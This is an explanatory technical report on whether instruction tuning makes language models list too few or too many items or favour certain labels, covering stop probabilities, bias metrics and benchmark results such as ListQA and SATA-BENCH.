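# How instruction tuning affects the number of items language models list and the labels they choose

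## What is the suspected bias, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Instruction tuning takes a language model that only continues text and trains it further to answer requests. Every widely used chatbot has gone through it. Some researchers suspect that it also biases models, making them list too few or too many items, report certain numbers too often, or choose some labels more often than the input warrants.

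A model asked to list every US state whose name begins with M might stop after Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan and Minnesota, omitting Mississippi, Missouri and Montana. It may have failed to recall those three or made a one-off mistake. It may also tend to stop at around five items whatever the topic, and only that general tendency would be a bias. To attribute this bias to instruction tuning, a reader would also need evidence that the tendency was weaker or absent before tuning.

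### How a model writes and ends a list

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

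P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A procedure called decoding then turns these probabilities into text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a loop in which the model computes the probabilities, then the decoder selects one token and appends it to the text.

A model's answer ends when the decoder selects a special end-of-sequence token. This mechanism does not fix the length of a list in advance. After "Minnesota" in a list of US states, the model gives some probability to ending and some to a comma or new line, which would lead to Mississippi. The stop probability is the probability that the model ends its list after a given item.

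Any calculation about complete answers has to include the stop. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that models pick, explains that a model writing "17" has first written "1", so the two answers overlap without a stop. A list of five states can likewise be the beginning of a list of eight. The study counts the end-of-sequence token, the end markers of chat formats, and a newline as stops. This works for single numbers, although a chat model may continue after a newline. It would work badly for lists, where a newline usually introduces the next item.

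Even a small chance of stopping after each item compounds over a list. If a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each item, the probability that it continues past the first seven and reaches the eighth state is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. More than half of its lists would stop before the eighth state.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time with the same model, prompt and settings. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. It does not change the model itself (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, 2026).

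In the 10% example, greedy decoding would never stop early as long as some continuation was more probable than stopping. But if training raised the stop probability after the fifth item from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding would end every list there, while sampling would still continue in 49% of runs. Comparing list lengths before and after tuning therefore means little unless both models use the same decoding method.

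### What tuning changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions, such as one about the capital of Germany, whereas a tuned model answers "Paris". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this example and another about when models stop writing. Given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated dates and scraps of web text. A tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, wrote two sentences and stopped.

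The first stage of tuning is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with model answers and train the model to make each token of the answer more probable, given the request and the answer so far. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

−Σ log P(answer tokenₜ | request, earlier answer tokens)

This is the same kind of objective as in the original training, applied to much less text. Developers normally leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than requests. They also wrap each exchange in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking and where each turn ends.

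*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a training format in which every answer ends with the end-of-sequence token. Training on an answer makes that token more probable at that point, just as it makes the answer's words more probable. An example answer that lists five items and then ends therefore also trains the model to stop after the fifth. Whether real tuning data contain enough such examples to shift list lengths in general is an empirical question.

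Learning when to end an answer is a large part of what makes a model look instruction-tuned. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the token probabilities of an untuned Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules. One slowly raised the probability of ending as the answer grew, another penalised repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of fifteen words. A language model acting as judge preferred the adjusted model's answers to those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B in 24.4% of comparisons, up from 2.4% for the base model without the rules. Without the rule about ending, the figure fell to 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any one rule. These rates measure the general quality of answers, not whether lists were complete.

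Preference training often follows. People, or a model in their place, compare two whole answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic method, developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. "Instruction tuning" here covers all of these stages unless the text names one.

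Supervised fine-tuning directly trains the model to produce the stop token where the example answers end. Preference training has no target for that token, but it can still make lists longer or shorter if judges tend to favour answers of a certain length.

### Producing a list, counting one, and choosing a label

Three behaviours are easy to confuse. One is producing a list, as in the M-states request, where the model must find the members of a set and decide when it has finished. *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 questions, tests this ability. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs received nominations for a particular choreography award while he was both performer and choreographer; the answer has three items.

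Counting the items in a given list is a different task from writing a list, because the items are already in the prompt and the answer is one number. A model could undercount a given list and still write complete lists, or count accurately and leave items out when it writes one.

Choosing a label means selecting from a fixed set, as when a model marks a film review positive, negative or neutral, or picks option B in a multiple-choice question. When each input gets one label, the length of the answer hardly matters, and the concern is whether the model picks some labels more readily than the input warrants. When a task allows several labels, the model must again decide when to stop. Evidence about one of these behaviours is at most weak evidence about the others.

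### Telling a bias from other errors

A bias is a tendency to err in the same direction across many inputs. If a model's lists are too short about as often as they are too long, its errors are not a bias, however many it makes.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven tuned models the same lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each contained. On lists of common English words, 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low, compared with 46% of Qwen 2.5 32B's. Qwen's errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low, but it often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. Averaging its overshoots and undershoots would hide this bias.

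Missing knowledge is harder to rule out, because it also makes lists short. A model that cannot recall Montana will leave it out even if it has no tendency to stop early. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, found that no model answering without extended reasoning reached 37% on their main score, which rewards correct items and penalises both omissions and inventions. Every model scored much higher when given the Wikipedia page behind each question. Much of the failure therefore came from poor recall, so a short list on such questions is weak evidence of a stopping bias.

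The counting errors have a different source. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when a model gave the wrong count, its internal activations usually still contained the right one. A simple statistical readout recovered it in 85% to 96% of those cases.

Instruction tuning can change what a model knows, which complicates any comparison of before and after. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that supervised fine-tuning on open datasets did not add knowledge. When they trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, the model mostly learned how to begin its sentences and what style to use. When they trained all the weights, its factual knowledge got worse. A shorter list after full fine-tuning could therefore come from lost facts as well as from a higher probability of stopping. Learned openings may also affect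 list length, since a model that begins "Here are five states" has largely set the length before naming any.

To judge bias in labels, a reader must also know how often each label is correct. Calling 70% of reviews positive is not in itself evidence of bias if 70% of them are positive.

Attributing a bias to tuning requires comparing a base model with its tuned version, and ideally with the versions in between. Some developers now publish these versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several such series, including OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released the base model and checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

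### Where the suspicion came from

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023; journal version, Itzhak and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential comparison of this kind. It adapted three classic psychology experiments to test language models for human-like errors of judgement. Each experiment had a control version and a treatment version that added the feature known to sway people.

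- **Decoy effect.** The control offers two products, say a cheap phone and a better, dearer one. The treatment adds a third that is inferior to one of the two, the target, but not to the other. People then drift towards the target, although nobody wants the decoy.
- **Certainty effect.** The control offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for sure. The first option has the higher expected value both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but people tend to switch to the sure thing.
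- **Belief bias.** The model judges whether an argument is logically valid. The control uses invented words and the treatment uses real objects, so that the plausibility of the conclusion can interfere with the logic.

The bias score is the share of treatment cases in which the model chose the target option, minus the same share in the control cases. Zero means no effect, and positive scores match the human pattern. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the treatment cases are those where plausibility and logic agree. The score therefore measures how much more often a model answers correctly when the two agree.

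| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
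| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 are tuned models derived from GPT-3, and DaVinci-003 was also trained with human feedback. Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on certainty and belief. Four of the differences in the table were not statistically significant, including the increases from T5 to Flan-T5 on certainty and from GPT-3 to DaVinci-002 on valid arguments.

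The decoy results are less clear-cut. Base GPT-3, which had no tuning, showed a strong position bias: it chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Its tuned descendant, DaVinci-003, scored closer to zero on both decoy measures.

That habit makes the low base scores hard to interpret, because a model that hardly responds to a question's content cannot show a bias in how it responds to that content. Itzhak and colleagues partly checked this by putting a few unrelated example questions in the prompt to show the format. Most base models still scored low, but base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above what Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. At least in that case, the tendency existed before tuning and appeared once the model was shown the format.

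The scoring method also differed. Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' choices from generated text, but inferred the base models' choices from the probabilities of candidate answers. They list this difference among the study's limitations, along with OpenAI's failure to disclose how it trained its models.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether tuning causes bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares these results with earlier ones by Hagendorff and colleagues, who reported that some intuitive biases of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped tuning datasets between models and traced cognitive biases mainly to the original training. In contrast, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt,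 such as a suggested answer, changed a model's response. In four of five model families, the cue changed the base model's response only about 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned version's.

*Instructed to Bias* did not test list length or label frequency. Its models chose between two or three options, or judged an argument valid or invalid, so they never had to decide when a list was complete. The belief experiment does use two fixed labels, but if a model answered "valid" too often in both the control and treatment conditions, most of that excess would cancel out in its score.

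## How are list-length and label biases measured?

The basic measure of length bias is the signed length error, which is the number of items a model lists minus the number in the correct answer. A model that lists five items when the correct answer has eight has an error of −3. A negative error means the model listed too few items, and a positive error means it listed too many.

The mean signed error can hide large errors because overcounts and undercounts cancel. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *SATA-BENCH*, a benchmark of 1,604 multiple-choice questions that each have several correct options. They reported the mean signed error, the mean absolute error (which ignores the sign), and how often a model selected the right number of options. GPT-4.1's mean signed error was −0.04, but its mean absolute error was 0.85 and it selected the right number on only 46% of questions. It was often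 wrong about the number, but not consistently too high or too low. Llama 3.1 70B had a clear bias toward selecting too few options, with a mean signed error of −1.12 and a mean absolute error of 1.48. Those figures imply that, averaged over all questions, it undercounted by 1.30 options and overcounted by 0.18.

A mean signed error of zero can also hide a tendency to list the same number of items whatever the correct answer. If a model always lists five items, it lists three too many when the correct answer has two and three too few when it has eight, so the average error over equal numbers of both is zero. Researchers can detect this by reporting the error separately for each length of correct answer. Xu and colleagues did so and found that under-selection grew with the number of correct options.

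### Precision, recall and the length ratio

Length says nothing about whether the items are right. Let n be the number of items listed, g the number in the reference answer, and c the number of listed items that are correct. Then:

- precision = c / n
- recall = c / g
- F1 = 2c / (n + g), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

If the reference has eight items and a model lists five, four of them correct, its precision is 4/5 = 0.8, its recall is 4/8 = 0.5 and its F1 is 8/13, or about 0.62. A list that is too short can have the same F1 as one that is too long. A model that listed 18 items, including all eight correct ones, would have an F1 of 16/26, which is also about 0.62.

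Dividing recall by precision does reveal the direction, because c cancels:

recall / precision = (c / g) / (c / n) = n / g

In the example, recall divided by precision is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which equals the five items listed divided by the eight in the reference. This identity holds for any single question with at least one correct item listed. Otherwise both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined. The identity is useful because many papers report precision and recall but not list lengths.

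A list with a ratio of 1 has the right length but may still be incomplete. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give the example of a question about which films won a South African award. Four films had won, and the model listed four, but one of those was only a nominee. The ratio was therefore 1 even though the list missed a winner, and precision and recall were both 0.75.

The identity fails for scores averaged over questions, which are what papers usually print. On each question, recall equals precision times n/g. Dividing average recall by average precision therefore gives

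Σ Pᵢ(nᵢ/gᵢ) / Σ Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the precision on question i. This is an average of the length ratios weighted by precision. Questions on which the model got nothing right drop out, however long its lists were.

Suppose two questions have four correct items each. A model lists two items for the first, both correct, and six for the second, only one of them correct. It lists eight items in total, the same number as the references, so its mean length error is zero. But its average recall is 0.375 and its average precision is 0.58. The ratio of recall to precision is therefore 0.64, which would suggest that the model listed about a third too few items.

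Averages published by Xu and colleagues show how much this matters. Their questions had 3.55 correct options on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio of average recall to average precision was 0.68, which matches the figure implied by the mean signed error. For Qwen2.5 14B, the ratio was 0.44, but the model selected only about 37% as many options as were correct, so the ratio gave the right direction of the bias but understated its size. Summing c, n and g over all questions before dividing avoids this problem because the identity holds for the totals.

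### Deciding which items match

All of these scores depend on deciding which listed items are correct, even when a model's wording differs from the reference, as with "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots". Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a program to extract each numbered item from the answer and pair listed items with reference items, one to one, to maximize total word overlap. A language model then judges whether the two items in each pair mean the same thing. Unpaired listed items count as wrong. When people checked 3,313 pairings, they found 3,303 correct, and they agreed with the language model's judgments on 92.8% of items.

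One-to-one pairing ensures that a film named twice is credited only once. It also keeps c the same in precision and recall, as the identity requires. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's "relaxed" scores do not meet this condition. Relaxed recall counts reference items that appear anywhere in the answer, including the surrounding prose, while relaxed precision counts only items extracted from the list, so their ratio is not a length ratio.

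The extraction step can also create a false length difference. If a base model writes its items in a sentence and its tuned version puts them on numbered lines, a program that reads only numbered lines will find more items in the tuned model's answer, even when both answers contain the same items. An incomplete reference can make a complete list look too long. Each *ListQA* reference comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a valid item missing from that table counts against the model.

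### Measuring label bias

The most direct measure of label bias compares how often a model chooses a label with how often that label is correct. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, divides the models' average label frequency by the frequency in human annotations. Among 500 posts, people assigned the topic "Technology" to 20 and the models to 8.25 on average, a ratio of 0.41. People assigned "Other" to 291 posts and the models to 356.75, a ratio of about 1.2. "Technology" has the more extreme ratio, but "Other" has the larger difference in percentage points, because the models' rate was 13.2 points too high for "Other" and only 2.4 points too low for "Technology". Ratios are therefore useful for finding rare labels that models neglect, while differences show which labels receive most of the misplaced answers.

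Total variation distance (TVD) combines the differences for all labels into one number. If G(y) is the true share of label y and M(y) is the share the model chose, then

TVD = ½ Σ |G(y) − M(y)|

Label bias can be measured by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of answers in which a model chooses each label and the share in which that label is correct. TVD runs from 0, when the shares match, to 1, and equals the share of answers that would have to change to make them match. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested models on 1,000 four-option questions, with each letter correct 250 times. Llama-30B chose A, B, C and D on 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the questions, so its TVD was ½ × (9.6 + 2.3 + 2.7 + 9.2) = 11.9 percentage points. *Mitigating Selection Bias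 in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) compares the same two distributions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also zero when they match but has no upper limit.

TVD can never exceed the error rate, because the shares can differ only if some answers are wrong, so a more accurate model has less room to show bias on this measure. In *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), base Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 41.0% of a balanced set of yes-or-no reading questions and had a TVD of 0.410, so essentially all its errors favoured one answer. The tuned version was wrong on 13.4% and had a TVD of 0.131. Its total bias was much smaller, but nearly all its remaining errors still favoured one answer. On another balanced set, about the properties of objects, the tuned model was about as accurate (86.3%, against 86.6% on the reading questions) but had a TVD of only 0.036.

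### Accuracy by class and average probabilities

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use two further measures. One is the relative standard deviation of accuracy across classes, or RSD:

RSD = √[ (1/|Y|) Σ (accᵢ − acc)² ] / acc

Here |Y| is the number of labels, accᵢ is the model's accuracy on inputs whose true label is i, and acc is its accuracy on all inputs. RSD is zero when the model is equally accurate on every label. It rises when the model is accurate mainly on inputs whose true label is the one it chooses most often.

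The other measure, BiasScore, uses the model's probabilities instead of its final choices:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/|Y||

The term p̄(y) is the average probability the model gives to label y. Reif and Schwartz average this probability within each group of inputs that share a true label, then average across the groups, so that a label that is common in the test data is not mistaken for one the model prefers. BiasScore is the total variation distance (TVD) between these averages and an equal split across the labels.

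RSD and BiasScore can differ sharply, even when a model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question in a balanced yes-or-no test. It is right on all the "yes" cases and none of the "no" cases, so its RSD is 1. Its BiasScore is only 0.05 if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 each time, but rises to 0.45 if that probability is 0.95. This matters when comparing a model before and after tuning, because tuning can make it more confident. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures, which often moved in opposite directions after tuning in their tests.

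A model can have high accuracy and still have a strong label bias. For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 film reviews are positive and 100 are negative. A model labels every positive review correctly but also labels 80 of the negative ones positive. Suppose also that it gives "positive" an average probability of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0.65 on negative ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% |
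| Accuracy on positive reviews | 100% |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 20% |
| Predicted minus true rate of "positive" | 98% − 90% = +8 points |
| TVD | 0.08 |
| RSD | 0.56 |
| BiasScore | 0.30 |

Accuracy and TVD look good here because negative reviews are rare, but the problem shows up in RSD and BiasScore, which give both classes equal weight. However, RSD could also be high without any general preference for "positive" if negative reviews were harder to recognise, perhaps because many were sarcastic.

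### Moving the correct option

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test because researchers can change which label is correct without changing the question. Zheng and colleagues took MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. The questions required the same knowledge, so the 27-point difference between A and D reflects the model's preference among the options.

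Moving every correct answer to the same option can reveal a difference between a base model and its tuned version that does not show up in ordinary accuracy. In the original order, Falcon-40B scored 51.8% and its tuned version scored 51.5%. With every correct answer at D, the base model scored 47.9% and the tuned version scored 69.1%.

Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether a model prefers a letter, such as D, or a position, such as last, which moving answers does not show. In one they shuffled the letters, so that B might mark the first option, and in the other they removed them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct letters, which is like RSD without the division by overall accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so the model's bias was mostly towards letters. Other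 models, including Llama-30B, still had a pronounced preference for certain positions without letters.

### What a fair comparison of base and tuned models needs

Bhatt and Ivanova tested six pairs of matched checkpoints from three model families. Each pair was a base model and a tuned model made from it, so the two did not differ in size or original training data. The researchers used the same prompt formats for every model and compared the probabilities of the same answer tokens. Each label was correct equally often, so any departure from equal shares was a bias.

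It is hard to give both models the same prompt, because a tuned model normally expects a chat template and a base model does not. Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave base models plain text and tuned models their chat templates in *CARTE*, a benchmark of questions about the regions of France. This suits each model, but any difference between them then includes the effect of the template. Running the tuned model both with and without its template would show how much the template contributes.

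Researchers must also compare the two models' answers at the same position in the reply. A base model may write "B" straight after "Answer:", while a chat model may begin with "The correct answer is", so the probability of "B" as the first token isn't comparable between them. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues reduced this problem by writing the start of the tuned model's reply themselves, leaving the letter as the next token.

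Differences in scoring method can distort a comparison just as much. Xu and colleagues read most models' selections from generated text. For several smaller models, they instead counted every option whose probability exceeded a threshold, which they chose separately for each model. The threshold partly determines how many options count as selected, so the length errors of the two groups are not comparable. In tests of written lists, the base and instruction-tuned models need the same decoding method, length limit and extraction program. They also need the same rule for where an answer ends, because a base model may finish one list and then start another in reply to a question it has generated.

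Finally, researchers must know the true distribution. This requires balanced classes or trusted counts for labels, and complete reference answers of widely varying length for lists. The target is also known when a model is asked for a random number between 1 and 100, because each number should be equally likely, and researchers can compute the model's probability for every answer exactly.

### Why examples in the prompt distort the comparison

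A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes solved examples. Researchers often give few-shot prompts to base models and zero-shot prompts to tuned ones. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did this in *ListQA*, arguing that without examples, a base model might fail because it misunderstood the format rather than because it lacked the facts. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge but not list length, because every example also shows the base model how long a list should be. If the base model's lists are then longer than the tuned model's, the cause could be the tuning or the examples.

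Examples can change measured label bias a great deal. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested Gemma-4-E2B and its tuned version with zero, one and three examples, and reported the TVD between chosen and correct letters in percentage points:

| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 6.6 |

With no examples, the base model chose A on 59% of questions, although A was correct on 21%. A single example removed most of that bias and hardly affected the tuned model, so the apparent benefit of tuning fell from 31 points to 4. It shrank less for Gaperon, a French-English model, from 8.2 points with no examples to 6.9 with three.

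The mix of labels in the examples seems to affect bias less than the choice of examples does. Reif and Schwartz varied the mix in prompts with eight examples and two possible labels, and bias rose notably only when one label appeared once or not at all. But when they compared five sets of examples for each task, the average RSD of base Llama-2 7B ranged from 0.35 with the sets that produced the least bias to 1.10 with those that produced the most. A single set of examples is therefore a poor basis for comparing two models.

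Examples in the prompt can also affect length. When Xu and colleagues added them, the mean signed error of three models moved from −0.25 to −0.42 options. Telling the models how many options were correct brought it to −0.08. *ListQA* also guides length by prompting every model for three to ten items.

A better test would give the base and tuned models the same examples, then repeat the comparison with examples whose lists are longer or shorter. If both models' lists match the examples in length, the prompt is setting the length. If the tuned model's lists are shorter than the base model's with every set of examples, tuning is a more likely cause.

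## Does instruction tuning change how many items a model lists?

The most direct evidence comes from *ListQA*, the benchmark of list questions by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran. In three pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version more often listed only one or two items, although every correct answer had at least three. However, the two versions got different prompts, and other studies have found tuned models listing too many items.

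### How ListQA works

A team of 44 annotators wrote the questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. A second annotator checked each question, and the team discarded about 10% of those submitted. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran later compared 481 reference answers with their source tables and found errors in eight.

Some questions ask only for names, while others also ask for details about each item. For example, one asks which stadiums and arenas with more than 15,000 seats opened in California between 2017 and 2024, and asks for the opening year, city, capacity, type and home team of each. Most questions include dates like these so that the correct answer does not change.

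The annotators could write answers of three to ten items, but the longest answer has eight. A third of the answers have three items, and the average is 4.67. A model that always listed four or five items would therefore be within two items of the right length on most questions. The benchmark also cannot show what happens when the correct answer has 30 items.

Models are told to list three to ten items, so a list of one or two breaks the instructions. The scoring program records a format error if the answer has no list, has fewer than three items, or uses the wrong structure, for example by adding details when only names were requested.

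### Short lists before and after tuning

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested the base and tuned versions of three models. They also ran the tuned versions with "thinking" switched on, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Version | Fewer than three items | No list | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 3.6 | 13.9 | 9.1 |
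| | Tuned | 29.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| | Tuned, thinking | 11.8 | 9.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Base | 6.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| | Tuned | 11.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| | Tuned, thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | Base | 10.2 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| | Tuned | 20.2 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| | Tuned, thinking | 0.7 | 0.0 | 18.2 |

When the models answered without thinking, all three tuned models had a higher share of very short lists, by 25.4, 4.7 and 10.0 percentage points. With more than 9,000 questions, chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may make models more conservative.

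An answer in the "No list" column may still name one or two items in a sentence. Base Gemma gave many answers without a list, so its true rate of short answers could be well above 3.6%. But even if all the base-model answers without a list were short and none of the tuned-model ones were, the tuned models would still have higher rates of short answers, by 11.5 percentage points for Gemma, 3.1 for the smaller Qwen and 4.2 for the larger one.

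F1 rose in all three models even as very short lists became more common, which is possible because wrong items lower F1. If the correct answer has four items, a model that lists two of them plus two wrong ones has an F1 of 0.5. Dropping the two wrong items raises its F1 to 0.67, although the list is then half the correct length. Tuning may have made the models leave out uncertain items. It may also have helped them recall more facts on some questions while making them stop too early on others. Separate precision and recall scores for the base models would help distinguish these explanations, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report only F1 and format scores for those models.

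### Why the comparison does not settle the cause

Only the base models' prompts included solved examples, five before each question. Every example answer had at least three items, so the examples could explain some or all of the gap.

The decoding settings may have differed too. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran these models with each checkpoint's default settings, and developers can choose different defaults for a base model and its tuned version.

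The measure covers only one kind of error. For example, it does not count a list of three items as too short when the correct answer has eight. The results therefore do not show whether tuning shortened lists in general. The base models might also have listed far too many items on other questions, which this measure would not detect.

The counting program may also introduce errors. Its published search pattern matches an item only if a line break comes before the item's number, so it would miss the first item of an answer that began directly with "1." and count a correct three-item list as having two. The program did count the first item in the paper's printed examples, so the code may handle this case, or those answers may have begun with an introductory line. Counting a few hundred answers from each version by hand would show whether the program misses first items.

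Base models often fail to stop without examples in their prompts, so removing the examples would not make the comparison fair. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested whether models kept their answers within a stated length. Without examples, base Llama 3 8B broke the limit in 71.6% of cases and wrote 1,935 words on average. Its tuned version broke the limit in 7.0% of cases and averaged 145 words. On a second set of prompts, the gap was much smaller, with 27.9% for the base model and 20.0% for the tuned version. In a test of list length, a base model could look better at avoiding short lists with examples and prone to endless lists without them.

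In *How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2025) compared base and tuned models more closely, but on sentence length. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for sentences with an exact number of words, in English and Italian. They gave the tuned version instructions and mostly gave the base version openings to continue, such as "This is a sentence with N words:". The tuned version came much closer to the target. Its average signed error was −0.07 words in English and −0.08 in Italian, so its sentences were very slightly too short on average. It also made fewer errors than the base version when the prompt styles were swapped, so the difference in prompts is less likely to explain the result.

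This result shows that tuning can make models match a requested length more accurately. It is weak evidence about open-ended lists, where the model has to work out how many items there are.

### What thinking does to short lists

Turning on thinking changes how a model runs without changing its trained weights. It sharply reduced the share of very short lists across the five open-weight models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested with and without it. For the two models not in the table, the share fell from 11.7% to 0.1% (Qwen 3.5 27B) and from 6.6% to 0.5% (Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B).

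The two Qwen models with base versions wrote fewer very short lists than those base versions did, even though the base versions were given examples. The tuned models could therefore still write longer lists.

Gemma's improvement is less certain. With thinking, its rate of very short lists fell by 17.2 points, but its rate of answers with no list rose by 7.5 points. Some answers that would have been very short lists may have become answers with no list.

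The closed models followed no common pattern. The rate fell from 13.4% to 9.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 (12.1% to 12.4%), and rose from 14.0% to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, whose F1 improved by 9.2 points. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 mini used reasoning to check its candidates and discard doubtful ones. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest instead that long reasoning can disrupt the format of the final answer. They tested neither explanation.

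These results show that a rate measured without thinking may not apply to the same model with thinking. They do not rule out tuning as a cause of short lists, because developers usually train models to reason in this way during the later stages of tuning.

### Lists that are too long

On the same benchmark, models also gave many lists that were too long. To check Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's scoring, people graded the items in three tuned models' answers to about 200 questions. GPT-5.4 listed an average of 5.4 items per graded answer, Claude Opus 4.7 listed 5.0 and Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B listed 7.0. Correct answers in the full benchmark average 4.67 items. The comparison is rough because the graded questions may have a different average. But Qwen's lists were long enough that it very probably gave too many items on average, even though 6.6% of its answers across the benchmark had fewer than three.

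Models can list too many items or too few. The 2022 film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won four Academy Awards. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B listed all four, then added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, which the film did not win. A question about Californian stadiums has five correct items, but Claude Opus 4.6 listed only three.

Models over-produce more in some tasks where they pick items out of a text. One is named-entity recognition, in which a model marks every person, place and organisation that a text mentions. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three tuned models the same written guidelines as their human annotators. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generally marked 30% to 90% more entities than people did. In English, for example, the count was 1,262, compared with 682 for the human annotators.

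In Hebrew and Korean, however, all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did. The models and guidelines were the same, so tuning cannot have given the models a fixed tendency to list too many or too few. The human counts are also open to some dispute, since annotators agreed with one another at an average F1 of 0.741. The best model agreed with people at an F1 of 0.497.

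Incomplete reference answers can make over-production look worse than it is. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) tested a system that used a language model to list the biomedical concepts in a passage. In 20 passages with 37 reference concepts, the system listed 104 that appeared to be wrong. A check found that 18 of these (17.3%) were supported by the passage but missing from the reference. Adding them would bring the reference to 55 concepts, still only about half the number the system listed. Most of the real errors were unwarranted inferences from the passage, such as inferring a broader biological process from a partial clue.

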